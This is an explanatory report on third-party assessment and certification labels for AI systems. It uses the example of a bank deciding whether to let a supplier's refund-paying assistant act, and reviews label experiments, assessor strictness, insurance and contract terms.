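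The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most serious risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found that only 18 had posted audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

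If lawmakers do want to reward developers for accepting assessments, they could limit the protection to the claim the assessor confirmed. The bank's supplier might then have a defence over refunds that version 3.1 paid in response to English text, but not over a leak of customer data or anything version 3.2 did. The supplier should lose even that defence if it withheld logs from the assessor.

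## How ordinary users respond to certification labels

The bank can read the supplier's statement, ask for the attack logs and write conditions into the contract, but its customers will probably see only a badge beside the chat window. Know Center (2026), for example, already awards a "Trustworthy AI" seal to AI tools, services, systems and models, and says it marks verified quality and responsible use. A customer can't tell from such a badge whether testers tried to steal refunds through the assistant, or how often those attempts succeeded.

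### Why a label might work

Users may respond to a label because it signals quality they can't see. Suppose one supplier spends $200,000 on protecting its assistant and another spends nothing. If customers can't tell the two assistants apart, they will trust both equally, and the careful supplier gains nothing from its spending. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. A label can solve the problem if only the careful supplier can earn it. If both suppliers can buy it for $500, it doesn't help customers tell which assistant is better protected.

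In theory, good suppliers will disclose their quality voluntarily if customers can check it and disclosure is free. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes this reasoning, known as unravelling. The best supplier discloses first. Customers then think less of those that stay silent, so the second-best has a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst is silent. In practice, the process often stops partway because sellers publish flattering results, hide the rest or make the information too complicated to compare.

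The other explanation is that a label leads people to trust the issuer rather than the system. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes the issuer as a "trust surrogate". A customer who has never heard of prompt injection can still trust an organisation whose staff understand it. If this explanation is right, the same label should be more reassuring to people who trust its issuer.

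### Calibrated trust

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Scharowski's dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats justified distrust as part of the goal of calibrating trust. A customer who trusts an insecure assistant too much might type in a password. Too little trust in a secure assistant might leave a customer waiting 40 minutes for a phone agent to do what the assistant could have done safely in a minute.

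Most experiments on AI labels have measured only whether the labels increase trust. That can't show whether a label is useful, because a label that makes everyone trust every assistant a little more helps people who trust a good assistant too little but harms people who trust a bad one too much. To find out whether a label is useful, researchers need to include both good and bad systems and test whether people with labels tell them apart better than people without.

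### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 lay people and then surveyed 302 people in Switzerland who were representative of the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each AI and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. The researchers then showed them the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which is based on an audit against 35 criteria, and asked them to rate the same AIs again as if each had been awarded the label.

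With the label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. These are small to medium effects. People still trusted a labelled AI with a diagnosis, a job or a loan less than they trusted an unlabelled one with music or routes.

In the survey, 81% of respondents preferred an AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. One interviewee dismissed its criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." Interviewees also wanted information about accuracy, which the label lacked, and some feared that a label without it could lead to "blind trust".

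Eleven of the 12 interviewees indicated that the label's definition of security covered what they had in mind, compared with two for "fair user interaction". But the label's example of a security criterion is encrypting data in transit, and an assistant that does this can still follow an instruction hidden in a receipt. Customers may find "security" the clearest word on a label without knowing which attacks it leaves out.

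de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments that compared separate groups of people. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job through an AI called MyJob, with or without a label. A more detailed label in the second experiment listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The third experiment used the detailed label and added a university admissions AI and two low-stakes AIs that recommended music and series.

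Participants rated two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. *Cognitive trust* is the belief that a system is competent, and *affective trust* is the feeling that it means well. The table shows the difference in points between participants who saw a label and those who didn't.

| Experiment | People | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
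| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The last row deserves the most weight because its sample approximated the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, while the first two samples came from social media and direct messages and included many students. The same detailed label had less than half the effect in the third sample.

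The rise in affective trust is odd. One item measured agreement with the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being". A label can show that experts checked some software against criteria, but it gives people little reason to think that the software cares about them. A badge on the bank's assistant might likewise make customers feel looked after in ways nobody tested.

In the third experiment, each person rated two systems. About half saw a label on the first system only, and the others saw no labels. Those who had seen a label gave the second system lower ratings than the others did, both for competence (3.92 against 4.21) and for their intention to use it (3.03 against 3.32). The difference in affective trust was small enough to be due to chance.

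A label could therefore hurt a small supplier that can't afford an audit, even if its assistant is just as secure. The experiment may exaggerate this effect, because participants read that the second system "has not received a certification label", a statement few real companies would print beside their product.

### Experiments in which labels changed little

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal, which fits the explanation that a seal's effect depends on trust in its issuer. But people who trust institutions may also be more trusting in general, so this doesn't prove that a better-known issuer would have increased trust. Participants wanted verification the most, even though they understood verification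 seals the least.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choosing how much of it to invest through an online bank. (The paper's abstract gives €10,000, but participants could enter any sum up to €100,000.) The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers:

- an AI called FinBot, with no information about its quality
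- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection organisation best known for checking cars
- FinBot with formal verification, in this case a mathematical proof that it works as intended
- a certified human adviser

Such a proof could show, for example, that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to a customer who wants to avoid risk. FinBot could still lose money, because the proof would cover only its software, not the stock market.

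| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Median investment | Mean investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €50,000 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €50,000 | €54,454 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €65,000 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €62,500 | €59,696 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed among the three AI groups by more than chance could explain. The medians differed by €15,000, but people favoured round figures such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can change the median considerably. The mean investments for the verified AI and the AI with no information differed by only about €4,300.

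The experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect of verification on investment. The sums varied so widely that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly €3,000 less to €12,000 more, and a bank would care about an extra €12,000 per customer.

Formal verification made people feel that they understood FinBot better. They rated their own understanding 3.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.95 for those given no information. The researchers hadn't explained formal verification at length or tested what people understood, so this may have been false confidence.

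Participants then read that, over five imaginary years, the investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, partly because of the market. This result had a much larger effect than any certificate. Ratings of the adviser's dependability averaged 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, and trust differed by 1.25 standard deviations. People treated five years of returns as evidence about the adviser even though luck could explain much of them.

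### Why the results differ

The text beside a label may explain much of how people respond to it. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified whether the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues described the certificate and then added, "However, this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly." That caveat is accurate and could narrow the expectation gap, but it may also have cancelled the certificate's effect. If so, some of the trust that labels gain in other experiments depends on leaving the caveat out.

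**Comparing two ratings from the same person** makes small changes easier to detect. Scharowski and colleagues could subtract each person's first rating from the second, so it didn't matter that some people trust AI far more than others. Their margin of error for the gain in high-stakes trust was about 2 points. With two separate groups of 151 people, it would have been about 7 points, and the 4.6-point gain in willingness to use low-stakes AI would probably have looked like chance.

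But people who rate the same AI twice, with a label in between, can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. No comparison group rated the AIs twice without a label, so some of the increase could come from the procedure. de Almeida and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups and still found gains, so the procedure can't explain the whole effect.

The same difference in method affects the findings about stakes. Scharowski and colleagues found that labels raised trust more for high-stakes uses, but trust in the low-stakes ones started at 67 out of 100 and had less room to rise. de Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned 846 people to high or low stakes and found that the label worked about equally well in both. Theirs is the stronger test, so a label on a banking assistant probably isn't more effective just because money is involved.

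Familiarity does not seem to fully explain whether a label raises trust, although people may ignore seals they don't recognise. Germans know TÜV well, but its certificate had no measurable effect on trust. In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, trust rose even though the label was new and participants knew its issuer only as a specialised foundation. Tausch and colleagues suggest that a label helps only until a system seems trustworthy enough. An online bank may already seem trustworthy enough without one.

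**All of these experiments used imaginary situations.** Participants risked no real job, loan or inheritance, so they could give a high trust rating to please the researcher, or skip the certificate because the choice didn't matter. Stated trust is also an incomplete guide to behaviour. In the robo-adviser experiment, it explained about a quarter of the variation in the size of people's imaginary investments. The bank would learn more by showing the badge to a random half of its customers and comparing how many in each half use the assistant, although it still wouldn't know whether they should.

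### Whether labels help people choose better systems

Labels with several levels can tell people more than a badge that is either present or absent. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels. They trusted products with higher levels more, had stronger intentions to use them and thought they were worth more. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), an earlier experiment with 102 people, found the same pattern for trust with data security and privacy labels.

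In both experiments, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling label. This undermines the theory of unravelling, which predicts that customers will assume the worst about a supplier that discloses nothing. If labels are voluntary, a supplier with a red light can improve its image by removing the label. Lawmakers who want customers to see bad results would have to make labels compulsory.

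Pfeuffer's experiments show that people can read such a label, but the products were invented, so no label could be right or wrong. Erlei and colleagues came closer to testing calibration by giving people a choice of ten AI systems, some good and some bad. In one task, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of the systems. Some participants saw no information about quality, some saw each system's accuracy score, and some saw both the accuracy score and a score for the quality of the system's data.

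Seeing only the accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it helped less when most systems were bad. People who saw both scores avoided the bad systems but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. This excessive caution cost them about 20% of their potential earnings. For the bank's customers, this suggests that one relevant figure could be more useful than a general seal, provided the figure is right.

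OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes another experiment, in which 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Before they started, people with a certified system trusted it more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant. After they had used it, the system's reliability mattered most. When systems performed badly, certified ones disappointed people more than uncertified ones did, and the disappointment lowered trust.

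The certificate also had a useful effect, because people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. But good calibration also requires rejecting wrong advice, and lower vigilance could make that harder.

**None of these experiments tested whether labels help people tell secure AI systems from insecure ones.** Results about accuracy may not carry over to security, because users can often see when an AI gets something wrong, whereas an insecure assistant may answer every question correctly until an attacker finds its weakness. Users therefore have little chance to learn from experience that a security label is misleading, even though experience changed people's trust far more than certificates did in the robo-adviser experiment.

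Researchers could test directly whether labels improve calibration by attacking 20 working assistants, labeling the ones that resisted, and asking people to choose one for a task that involves private data. The labels would have improved calibration if people who saw them chose the secure assistants more often than people who didn't. The researchers should also label some assistants that failed, as a real certifier sometimes will, to find out how much harm a mistaken label does.

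### Whose label people want

People generally prefer issuers that don't seem to profit from the result. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch asked consumers which organisations they approved of as certifiers in four areas of AI decision-making. Consumers approved of the government most and preferred non-profit organisations to for-profit ones. The Swiss interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation "without any vested interest". OwnYourAI reports that lay users and experts in another study agreed on mandatory certification and stronger government oversight for high-risk AI.

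Many existing schemes would disappoint these people, because the supplier chooses and pays its assessor. But a popular issuer isn't necessarily a competent one. Blösser and Weihrauch note that some scholars favour self-declaration because outside bodies, including governments, may lack expertise and struggle to keep up with AI. A ministry's logo could reassure customers even if nobody at the ministry knew how to attack a chatbot. If customers trust the issuer rather than the system, their safety depends on how well the issuer tests.

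### When the worst suppliers want the label most

Certification labels can mislead users. In the early days of online shopping, for example, websites displayed the TRUSTe privacy seal to reassure visitors about how they handled personal data. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He found that 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites.

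Almost 95% of the certified sites were fine, but the seal was still a reason to be slightly more suspicious of a site, even though it made visitors more trusting. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered different things from TRUSTe's privacy rules, so some of the certified sites that failed the tests may have followed the rules and still sent spam.

Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, meaning the sites with the most to hide had the most reason to apply. A dubious shop may gain a lot from a seal, while a famous one gains little because customers already trust it. Proper checks would reject the dubious shop, but TRUSTe didn't check enough to keep such sites out. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its certified sites appeared to be safer than average.

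The same could happen with AI assistants. Suppose 800 of 1,000 assistants are secure and 200 are not, and that 10% of the secure ones and 40% of the insecure ones apply for a badge. Then 80 secure assistants and 80 insecure ones apply.

| | Insecure among assistants with the badge | Insecure among assistants without it |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer accepts everyone | 80 of 160 (50%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |
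| The issuer's test catches 90% of insecure applicants | 8 of 88 (9%) | 192 of 912 (21%) |

A customer who looks for the lax issuer's badge is more than three times as likely to end up with an insecure assistant as one who avoids it, while looking for the strict issuer's badge lowers that risk. The two badges could look the same, and they could have the same effect on trust in most of the experiments above.

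An issuer can also become lax after a careful start. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised yearly rechecks between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Such cases may be one reason consumers have grown more sceptical of web seals, a trend that *Why so skeptical?*, by Lins, Greulich and colleagues, sets out to explain. This scepticism protects people from bad seals, but it also makes good seals less useful.

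Labels can work when somebody checks their claims. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that restaurant hygiene grades improved kitchens' practices and drew customers towards better-graded restaurants. But a tester may need thousands of attempts to find an AI assistant's weakness, while a health inspector can see a dirty kitchen in one visit.

Before the bank puts a badge beside its chat window, it should ask the issuer how many applicants failed last year and how many had to fix something before they passed. The second number matters because some issuers, including the one behind the Swiss label, let applicants correct problems and then certify them. If both numbers are zero, either every applicant met the standard from the start or the issuer's checks are lax.

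## Deciding whether to rely on a tested AI system

The bank still has to decide whether to let the assistant pay refunds. It can do this in seven steps: compare the claim with the intended use, identify the assessor and its interests, check the tests and the assessor's access, check the date and version, ask for the full report, decide, and set conditions for revisiting the decision. The cheapest checks come first, so the bank can reject a useless statement before paying for experts.

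### Examining the statement

#### 1. Match the claim to the intended use

Before reading the statement, someone at the bank should write down what the assistant will do. Suppose in 2027 it will serve customers in English and Polish, read PDF receipts and the messages on incoming transfers, and pay refunds of up to $100. The September claim covers only English and receipts, so the bank has no evidence about Polish or transfer messages, and only indirect evidence about how the assistant will behave in 2027. The bank can ask for more tests or switch off Polish support and the reading of transfer messages.

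A supplier's claim that its assistant "passed a comprehensive assessment" is a poor reason to rely on the assistant. A certificate for the supplier's management system is no better, because a certifier can award one without anyone testing the assistant against attacks.

#### 2. Identify the assessor and its interests

The bank should ask who chose and paid the assessor, and how much of the assessor's income comes from the supplier. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. They doubt that these limits would suit auditors of frontier AI companies, because those auditors have few possible clients. A firm that tests ordinary business assistants has many possible clients, so the bank could reasonably apply the limits to it.

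If a bank asks who signed the statement about an AI system's security testing, "a leading independent firm", with no name, is a bad answer. The supplier's own security department may be good enough for a small decision, as long as the bank doesn't mistake it for an outsider. But the bank can't count on passing the blame to whoever signed. IANS warns that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones facing liability and regulators.

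#### 3. Check the tests and access

The bank needs to know how many different attacks the testers tried, whether they adapted after a failure, and which records the assessor saw. A finding that no attack succeeded is of little use without the number of attempts, since even 300 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

Sometimes the supplier will have refused the assessor access to evidence, such as the payment records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. The bank can do the same, but it should first ask why the supplier refused. The supplier may be unable to share its model provider's records because it doesn't control them, but that reason doesn't apply to its own logs.

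#### 4. Check the date and version

The supplier should give the bank a written list of every change made to the assistant, its underlying model, its instructions and its tools since the test. "Version 3.1 or later" and "substantially the same" are bad answers because they let the supplier, rather than the bank, decide which changes matter. The bank should also count the statement's age from the last day of testing. By January, the September evidence behind a statement issued on 16 November is more than three months old.

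#### 5. Ask for the full report

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises customers to get the provider's audit report or certification and look for gaps that affect their own use. It also advises them to ask for evidence of AI-specific controls, follow up on critical findings, and check that the provider's fixes work for their own use. For instance, a fix that stops attacks in English may not protect a bank whose customers write in Polish.

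The bank may not get the whole report. Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier companies, the board and relevant executives would see everything, while outsiders would get a summary, ideally with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. That attestation is a useful minimum for the bank to request. A summary written by the supplier alone is a bad answer, and so is an offer to show the report only after the bank signs the contract. The bank could reasonably accept a confidential copy that omits the text of the attacks.

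### 6. Decide

#### How much a confirmation should change the bank's mind

The bank requires that fewer than 1% of attempts produce an unauthorised refund. Suppose it thinks, before seeing any statement, that the assistant has a 60% chance of meeting this requirement. A strict assessor confirms the claims of 95% of systems that meet the requirement and 10% of those that don't. A lax assessor confirms the claims of 98% of systems that meet it and 80% of those that don't. The table applies these rates to 1,000 similar assistants, of which 600 meet the requirement.

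| | Strict assessor | Lax assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Good assistants confirmed | 570 of 600 | 588 of 600 |
| Bad assistants confirmed | 40 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Chance that a confirmed assistant is good | 570 of 610 (93%) | 588 of 908 (65%) |
| Chance that a declined assistant is good | 30 of 390 (8%) | 12 of 92 (13%) |

For the strict assessor, the same calculation in symbols is:

P(good, given confirmation) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10) ≈ 93%

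The lax assessor's confirmation raises the bank's confidence in the assistant only from 60% to 65%, because most bad assistants are confirmed too. A refusal would be much stronger evidence, since a good assistant would rarely fail such an easy check, but the bank is unlikely to see a refusal unless it asks.

#### How sure the bank needs to be

Let *B* be the bank's gain from relying on a good assistant, *L* its loss from relying on a bad one, and *p* the probability that the assistant is good. Relying brings an expected gain of *p* × *B* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. The gain is larger when

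*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If a good assistant would save the bank $100,000 and a bad one would cost it $400,000, *L* is four times *B* and the threshold is 80%. Only the strict assessor's statement meets it, at 93% compared with 65% for the lax assessor's.

#### Which guesses matter

All of these inputs are partly guesswork. The bank might base its 60% on how earlier suppliers did in its own tests. It can estimate the savings from staff costs, but the loss depends on how many thieves find the weakness and how quickly the bank notices. The hardest figure to find is how often an assessor confirms bad systems, because measuring it would require giving the assessor systems with known faults or repeating its work.

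The bank doesn't need exact figures, though, because it can change one input at a time and see when its decision to rely on the strict assessor would change.

| Input | Bank's estimate | Decision flips if the true figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant is good, before the statement | 60% | Below 30% |
| Good systems the assessor confirms | 95% | Below 27% |
| Bad systems the assessor confirms | 10% | Above 36% |
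| Loss divided by gain | 4 | Above 14 |

So the bank doesn't need to settle whether the assessor wrongly confirms 10% or 20% of bad systems, as long as it is confident that the figure is below about a third. But several smaller errors in its estimates can together change the decision. With a starting probability of 45%, a wrongful confirmation rate of 20% and a loss five times the gain, the statement raises the probability that the system is good to just under 80%, but the threshold for relying on it rises to 83%.

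Shopping around also weakens a strict assessor's statement. Suppose the supplier can approach five equally strict assessors and show the bank only a confirmation. If the assessors make their mistakes independently, a bad assistant has a 41% chance of getting at least one confirmation, and the bank's 93% falls to 79%, just below the threshold.

The bank can use an assessor's refusal rate as a rough check on its strictness. In the example, the strict assessor declines 39% of claims and the lax one 9%. A strict assessor may still have a low rate if weak suppliers avoid it or repair their systems first, but any assessor with a low rate should be able to explain it.

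### Choices between relying and refusing

#### Narrower permissions

The bank could instead use the assistant but have staff approve every refund above $25. Suppose this cuts the possible loss to $100,000 and the gain to $70,000, since staff do some of the work. The table gives the expected result of each choice, compared with zero for not using the assistant.

| Evidence | Full permissions | Staff approve refunds above $25 |
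|---|---|---|
| No statement | −$100,000 | +$2,000 |
| Lax assessor confirms | −$76,000 | +$10,000 |
| Strict assessor confirms | +$67,000 | +$59,000 |

With the lax assessor's statement, the bank should use the assistant with narrower permissions, as it would have without the statement. The strict assessor's statement justifies full permissions. Before anyone knows the result, a strict assessment is worth up to about $39,000 to the bank, including the benefit of avoiding a bad assistant if the assessor declines to issue a statement.

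#### The bank's own tests

If only a lax assessor has confirmed the claim, the bank could make 200 attempts itself and accept the assistant if no more than two produce an unauthorised refund. If the attempts are independent, an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass 6% of the time. If those rates are typical of good and bad assistants, a pass raises the bank's estimate of the probability that the assistant is good from 65% to about 97%.

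However, a bad assistant with a rate of 1.2% would pass 57% of the time. If most bad assistants are like that, a pass raises the probability to only 75%. A small test is good at catching serious failures but often passes assistants that fall just short of the standard, though these should do the bank less harm.

#### Contract warranties

In a warranty, the supplier promises that a fact is true and accepts liability if it isn't. The bank could ask for warranties on the refund figures, the tested version and notice of any change. Any cap on that liability matters as much as the promise. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It also cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that AI vendors' contracts typically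 have such a cap and no performance warranties.

Suppose the bank's supplier agrees to a warranty with the same cap, and the bank pays the supplier $60,000 a year. The most the bank could lose falls from $400,000 to $340,000, and its threshold falls from 80% to 77%. The bank would have to recover about $216,000 for the lax assessor's statement to be sufficient. Even then, it could recover only what the supplier is able to pay, and the supplier may recover very little from the company that makes the underlying model.

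#### Staged roll-out

The bank could also start by using the assistant for 5% of chats and limiting total refunds to $500 a day, so that a month of unnoticed theft would cost at most $15,000. It could then raise the limit in stages. A first month without problems is good evidence that accidental errors are rare, but weak evidence that the assistant can resist attacks, because thieves may not have noticed it yet.

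A staged roll-out also depends on being able to stop the system. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, reports in *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 32% thought they could do so within an hour. The bank should practise switching off the refund tool before any customer uses it.

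### 7. Set triggers for deciding again

The bank should choose its triggers before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a warning. Each trigger needs a person who watches for it and an action that follows automatically. For the refund assistant, the bank might choose these:

- If the supplier changes the model, the instructions or a tool, staff approve all refunds until someone has repeated the tests.
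- If the assistant pays more than five unauthorised refunds in a day, the operations desk switches off the refund tool.
- If the supplier misses the deadline for fixing a critical finding, the bank lowers the refund limit to $25.
- If nothing has happened after six months, the bank goes through the steps again anyway.

"We review our suppliers regularly" is a bad answer here, because it doesn't commit anyone to act. Many organisations don't even review regularly. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. But 24% did only a one-time assessment, and about a third had no process.

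### What other relying parties need

Other relying parties may read the same statement with different questions, and most of them can obtain less than the bank can.

| Relying party | What it needs to know | What it can usually obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whether the system resists attack in the buyer's own use | The statement, and often the report and its own tests if it asks before signing |
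| Insurer | How often losses will occur, how large they will be, and whether many customers could lose money at once | Answers on an application form, and sometimes a certificate or test results |
| Investor | Whether a failure could seriously damage the company | Published reports, and more if the investment is large enough to negotiate access |
| Regulator | Whether the company obeys the law and whom it could harm | Whatever the law lets it demand |
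| Affected member of the public | Whether the system could harm them, and who would pay | A badge or public summary, if that |

Brundage and colleagues argue that no single kind of audit suits every purpose. A buyer may only want to reduce its uncertainty before a private decision. A regulator may need evidence that is reliable even when the company has strong reasons to mislead it, so a report that is sufficient for the buyer can be too weak for the regulator.

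Investors have another reason to care about audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, points out that a leading AI company that went public without employing auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if its shares later fell because of an AI failure. Kahn also reports that the institute Brundage founded to promote such audits is funded in part by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance tied to its own certificate and would benefit if audits became normal.

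The public is in the weakest position. A customer can refuse to use the assistant, but someone whose payslip it leaks from a joint mortgage application may never have used it. In some places, a statement could also count against that person in court. According to CSIS, a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five verification organisations in a pilot from July 2027, and their confirmations will carry defined weight as evidence in civil lawsuits. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go further by creating a presumption that the company isn't liable for harms in the verified category. A victim could defeat that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of, for example, intentional misconduct.

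Such a presumption could be fair if verifiers are strict. With the lax assessor in the example, 80% of the bad systems would receive the presumption. CSIS supports licensing verifiers, and discloses that Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored its research.

### How insurers use AI audits

Most insurers in 2026 seem to be limiting their exposure to AI before working out how to assess it. CSIS cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for instance, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it.

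The bank should read its insurance policy before it estimates *L*. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to Lloyd's insurers, includes a specimen exclusion for claims over promises that a chatbot or virtual customer service agent allegedly made. If the assistant promised a customer $5,000 and the customer sued, a bank with that clause would pay for the case itself. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow their cover through definitions and application questions, so searching the policy for "AI exclusion" isn't enough.

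Insurers that assess AI mostly ask how the company manages it. Hopkins suggests seven questions for application forms, including who checks the AI's output, what training its users get and how the company protects the system from cyberattack. The list doesn't include a request for a test report. Underwriters also look for audit trails and human oversight when policies come up for renewal, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*. But a practitioner quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* couldn't confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion.

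A few specialist insurers rely on tests. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover to each customer that holds its certificate, which requires new outside tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says its certificate allowed leading insurers to cover its AI-specific risks for the first time (InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). The reinsurer Munich Re instead pays out if an AI system's performance falls below a level agreed in advance.

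Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* correctly points out that an evaluator who also sells the insurance isn't independent. But an insurer that pays the claims when a system it certified fails has more reason to test carefully than an assessor who collects a fee either way. The bank should therefore check who pays the claims. The insurer Beazley issues AIUC's policies, so Beazley presumably bears much of the loss when AIUC certifies a bad system.

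Nobody appears to have shown publicly how to turn a security test score into an insurance price. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports Gallagher Re's argument that standard benchmarks weren't designed to predict losses and can't show whether one fault would affect many policyholders at once. Insurers can also have a reason not to look for weaknesses in a customer's system, because an insurer that finds one and does nothing about it may itself be liable, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. The bank therefore shouldn't treat "fully insured" as evidence of security until it knows what the insurer examined.

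### What buyers ask for

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, and to specify the level of assurance, the risks and the auditors' accreditation. A large public buyer could obtain terms that one bank can't, and smaller buyers could then ask for the same report. The audit requirement is still only a recommendation, and it would apply more to the makers of underlying models than to suppliers like the bank's.

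There is little evidence about what private buyers request. In Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026), a survey of 525 US professionals, only 36% said their boards regularly discuss AI risk from third parties. Schellman, which sells audits, also claims in the headline that only 27% of companies "actually are" ready. That figure is the share of respondents who called their governance programmes fully mature, and a company might pass an audit without a fully mature programme.

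The published findings from Schellman and the World Economic Forum don't show how many buyers ask to see the attack tests. An organisation could count as having "assessed" an AI tool after sending its supplier a questionnaire, even if the supplier answered "yes" to every question and nobody checked the answers.
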